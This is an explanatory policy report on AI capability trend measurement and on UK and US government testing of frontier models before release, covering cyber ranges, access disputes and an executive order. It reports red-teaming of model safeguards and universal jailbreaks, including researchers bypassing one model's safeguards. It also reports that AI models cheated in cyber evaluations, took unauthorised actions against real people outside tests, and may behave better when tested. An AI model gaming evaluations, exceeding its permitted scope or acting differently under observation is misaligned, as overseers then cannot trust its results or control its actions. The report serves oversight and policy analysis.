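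Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve using only the data up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

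Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines usually described the trend best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has too little data from before reasoning models existed.

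This is good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up around 2024. But the agreement between the measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because companies trained reasoning models heavily on these kinds of problems, where a computer can check the answer. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the index partly reflects their choices. The same kind of measurement error could make both Epoch's index and METR's horizon appear to accelerate.

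*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different benchmark. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months, but put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate. Estimates from different sets of tasks seem to agree better on how quickly AI is improving than on how long a task it can do.

### What the measurements miss

Lewis objects more broadly that AI capability has no proper unit. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same increase on a cold day as on a hot one, but nobody knows whether an extra hour of time horizon, or an extra point on Epoch's index, always represents the same improvement. If every extra hour did, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the AI progress before it. Epoch's index shows steady growth and METR's chart shows exponential growth, but Lewis thinks the two charts are essentially the same, with different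 vertical axes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. They found evidence that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take 30. Improving from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

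GPT-4 was near the bottom of this flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it, so some of the rapid growth between them probably comes from the choice of tasks. But growth since early 2025 took place entirely above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch cannot explain it. An hour of human work is also a measure that employers and regulators can understand, even if it is not a unit of intelligence.

METR's tests suggest that the choice of a logistic curve matters less than *How to game the METR plot* implies. The essay argues that the straight trend line follows almost automatically from this choice. METR tried eleven other methods on Opus 4.6, some of which assumed no particular shape. The results of the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, or roughly two months of progress at the current pace. The choice of curve also doesn't affect how many tasks a model solves or when a company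 releases it.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks have little in common with real work because a computer scores them, they rarely involve scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and they don't include other people. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. In other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

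The human times could bias the results in either direction. METR thinks its times are too long because the people it hires lack context, which would make the horizons too long as well. But METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's November tests included some work that requires judgement. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI's limits, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

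The series also leaves out models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that Anthropic's internal models contradict the view that Mythos was a one-off jump in an otherwise unchanged pace of progress, a view one could defend from public models alone. A government that tested only what customers can buy, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, would miss those internal models. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, especially those of systems that can automate AI research.

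### What a government can decide from a trend line

A trend line is most useful for deciding when to act. If the time horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, in roughly ten months. If it doubles every seven months, that would take about nineteen months. If the current horizon is really half or twice the estimate, each date moves later or earlier by one doubling time. A government could reasonably plan for models with month-long horizons to arrive between mid-2027 and early 2029. Without any measurements, that range would be several years wider. It applies only to the kind of tasks that METR uses.

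Forecasts like this can go wrong quickly, even when experts make them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher, revisits the researcher's 14 January predictions for the year. By February, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

Some decisions can tolerate errors of this size. A government can use the trend to decide how often to review its rules, to hire evaluators before it needs them, or to pay for harder tasks before the current ones become too easy. It can also order more specific tests after a sudden jump, such as AISI's tests of hacking ability. If the jump turns out to be noise, the government will have wasted some money and staff time.

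A government cannot determine from the trend whether a particular model is safe to release. For example, two models with the same time horizon could have very different safeguards.

A time horizon would also make a poor legal threshold. If a law had imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above ten hours, Opus 4.6 would have been covered when measured on METR's full set of tasks (12 hours) but exempt when measured on the private tasks alone (just over seven hours).

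## A government evaluation institute without legal powers: the UK AI Security Institute

To find out whether a particular model is dangerous, a government needs someone to test it. In the UK, AISI tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before the public can use them. No law obliges companies to cooperate, and in September 2026 AISI lost part of its access for several weeks.

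### Origins, money and staff

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Indian Express. That November he announced the institute at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

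AISI belonged to the science department until July 2026. The government then broke up that department and moved both AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's findings should now reach the people who make AI policy more directly.

In May 2026 AISI had roughly 100 staff, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

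The government has committed £360 million (about $480 million) to AISI, while CAISI, its American counterpart, will receive about $10 million this year. Even spread over ten years, AISI's funding would be nearly five times as much per year. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and give it the formal legal basis it lacks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

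Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's testing software. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul to discuss common methods. Having an institute does not guarantee a government access to models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it.

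### From access to report

AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July 2026 that it received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. When a parliamentary question in January asked about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, he had replied that the government gives no running commentary on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing, kept its findings private or never received the model.

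AISI starts its tests of hacking ability with short exercises called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its set has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A real attack requires combining many of the narrow skills that these tasks test separately.

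AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers. It gives a model a starting point and an objective, and lets it work until it succeeds or uses up a fixed budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). It repeats the attempt, often ten times. AISI found that raising the token budget changes which tasks models can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff cannot assume that every recorded success is genuine.

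A separate team attacks the safeguards. In spring 2026 the team needed about six hours to get past those on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. AISI passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says this kind of joint work has strengthened safeguards in widely used products.

Companies do not give AISI's researchers information about how they trained their top models. AISI publishes some of its research and shares the rest only with certain government agencies and companies. Withholding a working method of attack makes sense, but Parliament and the public are left to take much of AISI's work on trust.

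### What the Frontier AI Trends Report adds

By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. In December it combined two years of results in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises. Models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 10% two years earlier. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months.

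The report's most distinctive contribution is measuring safeguards, which METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index do not cover. AISI recorded how long its specialists took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safety rules on many requests. The time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The increase is encouraging evidence that companies can make misuse harder, although AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

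AISI made no policy recommendations. One of its headline numbers, a doubling time of eight months, went out of date almost immediately. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even this faster trend.

### Claude Mythos Preview

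Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in people believing its model was extraordinarily powerful, so an outside test was valuable. AISI published one six days after the announcement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

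The more important result came from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

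Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is probably the better measure of progress. The model's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. But the network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

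The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview had now solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The likely reason is that AISI had first tested an early internal version. Its later results came from the stronger version that Glasswing participants received. Early access can thus mean testing a model that is not quite finished and publishing results that understate what users get.

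Six days is very fast compared with the uplift trials, but the evaluation may have taken longer than that. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had access before the announcement, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI had also already built a suitable test, The Last Ones, and run earlier models on it.

### How big was the jump?

AISI's results did not settle whether Mythos Preview was a leap or a continuation of an already rapid trend. Epoch AI tried to answer this from all the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It distinguished two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and developing a way to use it, called an exploit.

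Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index for exploits, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This is good evidence of a real jump, though the size of the jump is uncertain. Epoch's result is not fully independent of AISI's evidence, because the benchmarks include AISI's ranges and challenges, and the ranges contributed much of the improvement.

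It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software project, had reportedly already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

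This careful answer came two months after the announcement and two days after Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5. In April, anyone deciding how urgently to patch their systems had to rely on Anthropic's claims and AISI's quick test.

### Five months to build, solved at the first attempt

AISI had seen early that its tests needed to be more realistic. In February 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described a move from public capture-the-flag challenges towards custom ranges with realistic networks and defensive tools. The ranges in AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview still had no defensive tools, and AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

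AISI responded with a series of harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections and runs automated protective software. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, as it had in The Last Ones.

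Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). A model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
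| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Both models worked without human help. They did original security research to complete the range, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions, so the result is much firmer than April's three out of ten.

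The conditions favoured the attacker, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

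AISI had also made a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, although they still had no login credentials. In effect, they began as attackers who already had a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could break into such a network from outside, but much better evidence about what they can do once inside. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the task was still hard. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

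AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he did not think the test proved that the models could evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

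AISI's problem with Zero Energy was partly that models improve quickly while ranges take months to build. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles in the five months AISI spends building a range. To stay useful for another year, the range has to be hard enough for models that can complete hacking tasks about twelve times as long as the best model could when work began. If the range is too hard, though, every model fails and AISI learns little.

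AISI at least found out within months, and its warning can still reach defenders before most attackers have comparable tools. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Until then, attackers who want to use the Astra models have to get around OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving AISI access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that AISI had never before missed a major model in this way, and that comparable American organisations did have access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Only days earlier, AISI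 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so at first the lack of access looked as if it might be Anthropic's decision alone.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies".

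On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name all the others. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

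Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 40 days. Neither is long compared with the other delays in gathering evidence. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by less than 10% in 17 days. But even a short interruption at the wrong moment can prevent AISI from testing a model before release.

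In June the US government required licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. A week later researchers warned MPs that the UK could not count on continued access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

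### Should AISI have legal powers?

AISI cannot require a company to provide a model or stop it from releasing one. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). oliritchie makes a similar case in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. If AISI discovered a serious risk, it could advise the developer to reduce it, but the developer could refuse.

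In May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's testing before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate. She wanted mandatory vetting. The case supports a power to act more than a power to get access, because a company can ignore a weakness even when it is known.

The government has long held that regulators should deal with AI at the point of use. Narayan repeated this position in January 2026, in reply to a parliamentary question about what ministers could do if AISI thought a model might seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The approach works for hospitals and banks, which already have regulators, but works badly when a criminal uses a general-purpose model at home,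 because the company that released the model may be the only party a regulator can reach. By July, Narayan was still defending voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation.

One fear is that AISI would lose companies' cooperation if testing became compulsory. Companies now give it unreleased models, switch off safeguards for its tests and repair the weaknesses it finds. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to make the company's engineers help with the tests. If AISI could also block a release, the company would have a reason to share as little as possible. Drug companies and carmakers do accept compulsory review, so the fear may be exaggerated. However, Britain has no major AI developer, and a foreign company could respond by launching later in the UK or not at all.

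The events of September do not make a strong case for new powers. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations, so a British law requiring testing before release in the UK would not have applied to it. A law that demanded the model anyway would have conflicted with a request from the White House. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, it could regard foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and a legal demand would reinforce that impression.

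Parliament would also have to decide what a duty to test covers. A model can do more when it has tools, login details and internet access, and companies can change all of these after release. A body with the power to demand the most dangerous models would need closer supervision than AISI has had. The chair of the Commons committee investigating AI complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that AISI took almost two months to respond to a meeting request and then proposed a date when MPs were away. In July 2026, models in AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised actions against real people outside the tests.

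A deal between governments could also secure access, and researchers at the University of Surrey recommend one instead of commercial contracts. It would at least involve the American government, which interrupted access in September. But that government changed its position twice within a few weeks and might do so again.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers by maintaining Inspect as a common standard and setting requirements that firms would have to meet for sensitive work. They also want it to research ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace what AI agents do. No foreign government could easily stop this work, and it would use expertise that AISI already has. But it would not have shown anyone in April what Mythos Preview could do to a company network.

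AISI can always test models whose weights anyone can download. In July it found that the best of these were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It could also buy access to any closed model on public sale, though only with the safeguards on. It could test a model like Mythos 5.1 only if the developer invited it to, because the developer gives that model only to partners it has chosen.

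## Government testing before release in the United States

The leading AI developers are American companies, so the US government has far more leverage over them than Britain has. But its testing centre, CAISI, depends on voluntary agreements, as Britain's AISI does. Other parts of the government hold that leverage, and they used it twice in the summer of 2026. An export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models it had already released, and a government request led OpenAI to hold back a new one.

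### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but the institute's main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. CAISI later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its older ones to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan,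 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The centre's name changed again in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its public work carries the older name, CAISI.

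According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the small office's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is supposed to guard against other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so it both tests American companies' models and defends their interests abroad.

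CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's. The laboratory trial with novices would have used almost a fifth of CAISI's budget for a year. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

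By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. CAISI still publishes other work. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring uplift, and in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks it had built with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This work may improve future evaluations, but it does not include CAISI's findings on the models it tests now.

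In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Publishing the findings would be one way to address that concern.

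### What the June order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. The text he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process with four steps:

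1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that it reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
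4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order does not mention CAISI, which also tests for biological and chemical risks. The agencies have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, and CNA reports that CAISI plays some role in the resulting framework.

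Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company can take part and offer fewer. Summaries often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* does.

The order does not specify what happens after a worrying test result. Officials can share their assessments with developers, but developers have no duty to fix the model or postpone its release. Under Section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. Early testing would therefore help mainly through the order's other measures, which direct agencies to strengthen federal computer systems and to create a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate the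 repair of software flaws. A month's warning of a model with powerful hacking abilities would help these efforts even if nobody delayed its release.

Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework limits which government employees can use a model under review and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. Several officials, rather than one office, conduct the review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that companies choose to submit and does not restrict open models after release. Chinese developers have little reason to take part, since they do not seek the U.S. government's approval.

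### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The administration's first restrictions on AI models predate this framework. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* explains that Fable is a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

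Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The most detailed account, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do hacking tasks that Anthropic had meant to block.

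Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and that defenders do such work routinely. More than a hundred cyber security leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government did not disclose a specific threat. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

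A successful bypass alone is weak grounds for withdrawing a model, because AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. The government needed to show that an attacker could do substantially more with Fable 5 without its safeguards than with the models already available. It may have had such evidence, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

Some observers doubted that security was the real motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two sides were in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials were not seriously frightened by Fable 5 and wanted to punish the company. This remains a suspicion. The feud is a reason to publish the evidence, but it does not show that officials invented the concern.

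The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 1 July. In the letter lifting them, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. None of these reported terms required the restored Fable 5 to pass a test.

The nineteen days led to some promises of cooperation and a tighter limit on the more capable model. They may also have given Anthropic time to fix the bypass. In the meantime, defenders, like everyone else, had no access to either model. A narrower order, such as one requiring Anthropic to block the specific hacking tasks, might have reduced the risk without cutting off access, if Anthropic could have blocked them quickly.

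### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

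OpenAI said it had shown officials the model's capabilities before the launch, but the government does not seem to have published any test result that explains its request. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that the criteria for choosing the partners are also unpublished. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to the limit as the best way to get wider access, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

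The preview gave the chosen partners a head start of about two weeks, which is enough time to scan some important software but short compared with the time repairs take. After Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was still rising in the second month. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said how many flaws the GPT-5.6 partners found or fixed, so the value of the delay is unknown.

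AISI's later results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was less dangerous than its immediate successors. It never took over AISI's hardest simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol could still have helped people attack weaker targets. If the government had run similar tests in June and published the results, the public could have judged whether two weeks was too long, too short or unnecessary.

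### The dispute over de facto licensing

No American law requires a company to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Adam Conner argues in an August article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that regularly criticises Trump, that the administration has nevertheless created the equivalent of a licensing system.

Conner accepts that no single measure amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. The government sets a secret standard for which models it wants to see, and it influences who gets them first. When it was dissatisfied with Anthropic, it used export controls to force the company's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" limit and waited for approval. In Conner's view, every developer now knows what could happen if it refuses a request.

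Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. On the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really set up an involuntary system of approval before release, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The administration rejects this description. It has stressed that the framework is voluntary, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes, and it can point to the order's explicit disclaimer. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models and said that such "government overreach" would have "chilling effects". The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, sees it as formalising what companies had already begun to do. OpenAI, for example, had a programme that gave trusted defenders access before the public.

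The administration also has a legal argument on its side. Just Security points out that Trump could not have imposed licensing without a law authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. This is good reason to believe that the order itself is not a licensing rule. It does less to rule out informal pressure, because a court can review a request only if a company is willing to challenge it. A lawsuit could easily take longer than the two weeks OpenAI waited, and the company would still need the government's goodwill for its next model.

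Conner's description fits the events of June and July well, because OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6 widely until the government agreed. It is harder to say whether the description still fits, because both cases came before the framework was finished and outsiders have seen little of how officials have used it since. If a company declined to submit a covered model, released it and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence for the administration's position.

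Even if it is a licensing system, it has a large gap because it does not restrict open models after their release. In July, AISI found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. American companies could face delays while attackers waited a few months and downloaded a comparable model. The delay can still be useful if defenders use the time, so what they do with early access matters at least as much as how long the government keeps the model.

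Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to letting a president decide alone and in secret. Conner warns that the administration could make one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner does not claim that either has happened.

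### What fits into 30 days

Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the government wants to know. The time that earlier evaluations took gives a rough guide:

| Evidence | Time needed in earlier cases | Possible in 30 days? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking ability, with a suitable test ready | One to two weeks for a typical METR evaluation; AISI published on Mythos Preview six days after its announcement | Yes |
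| Hacking ability, without a hard enough test | Five months to build AISI's Zero Energy network | No |
| Strength of safeguards | Hours to find a way past them, then time for repairs and new tests | Probably, for a first round |
| Rare misbehaviour | About 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 | Only if the runs are short and the model does not behave better during tests |
| Help to novices in a laboratory | Eight weeks of sessions after more than a year of preparation | No |
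| Harm in real use | Starts after release | No |

Thirty days is therefore a reasonable period for testing hacking ability, the one thing the order tells agencies to measure. It is also short enough that the results will still be current when testing ends. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows by only about 16% in 30 days.

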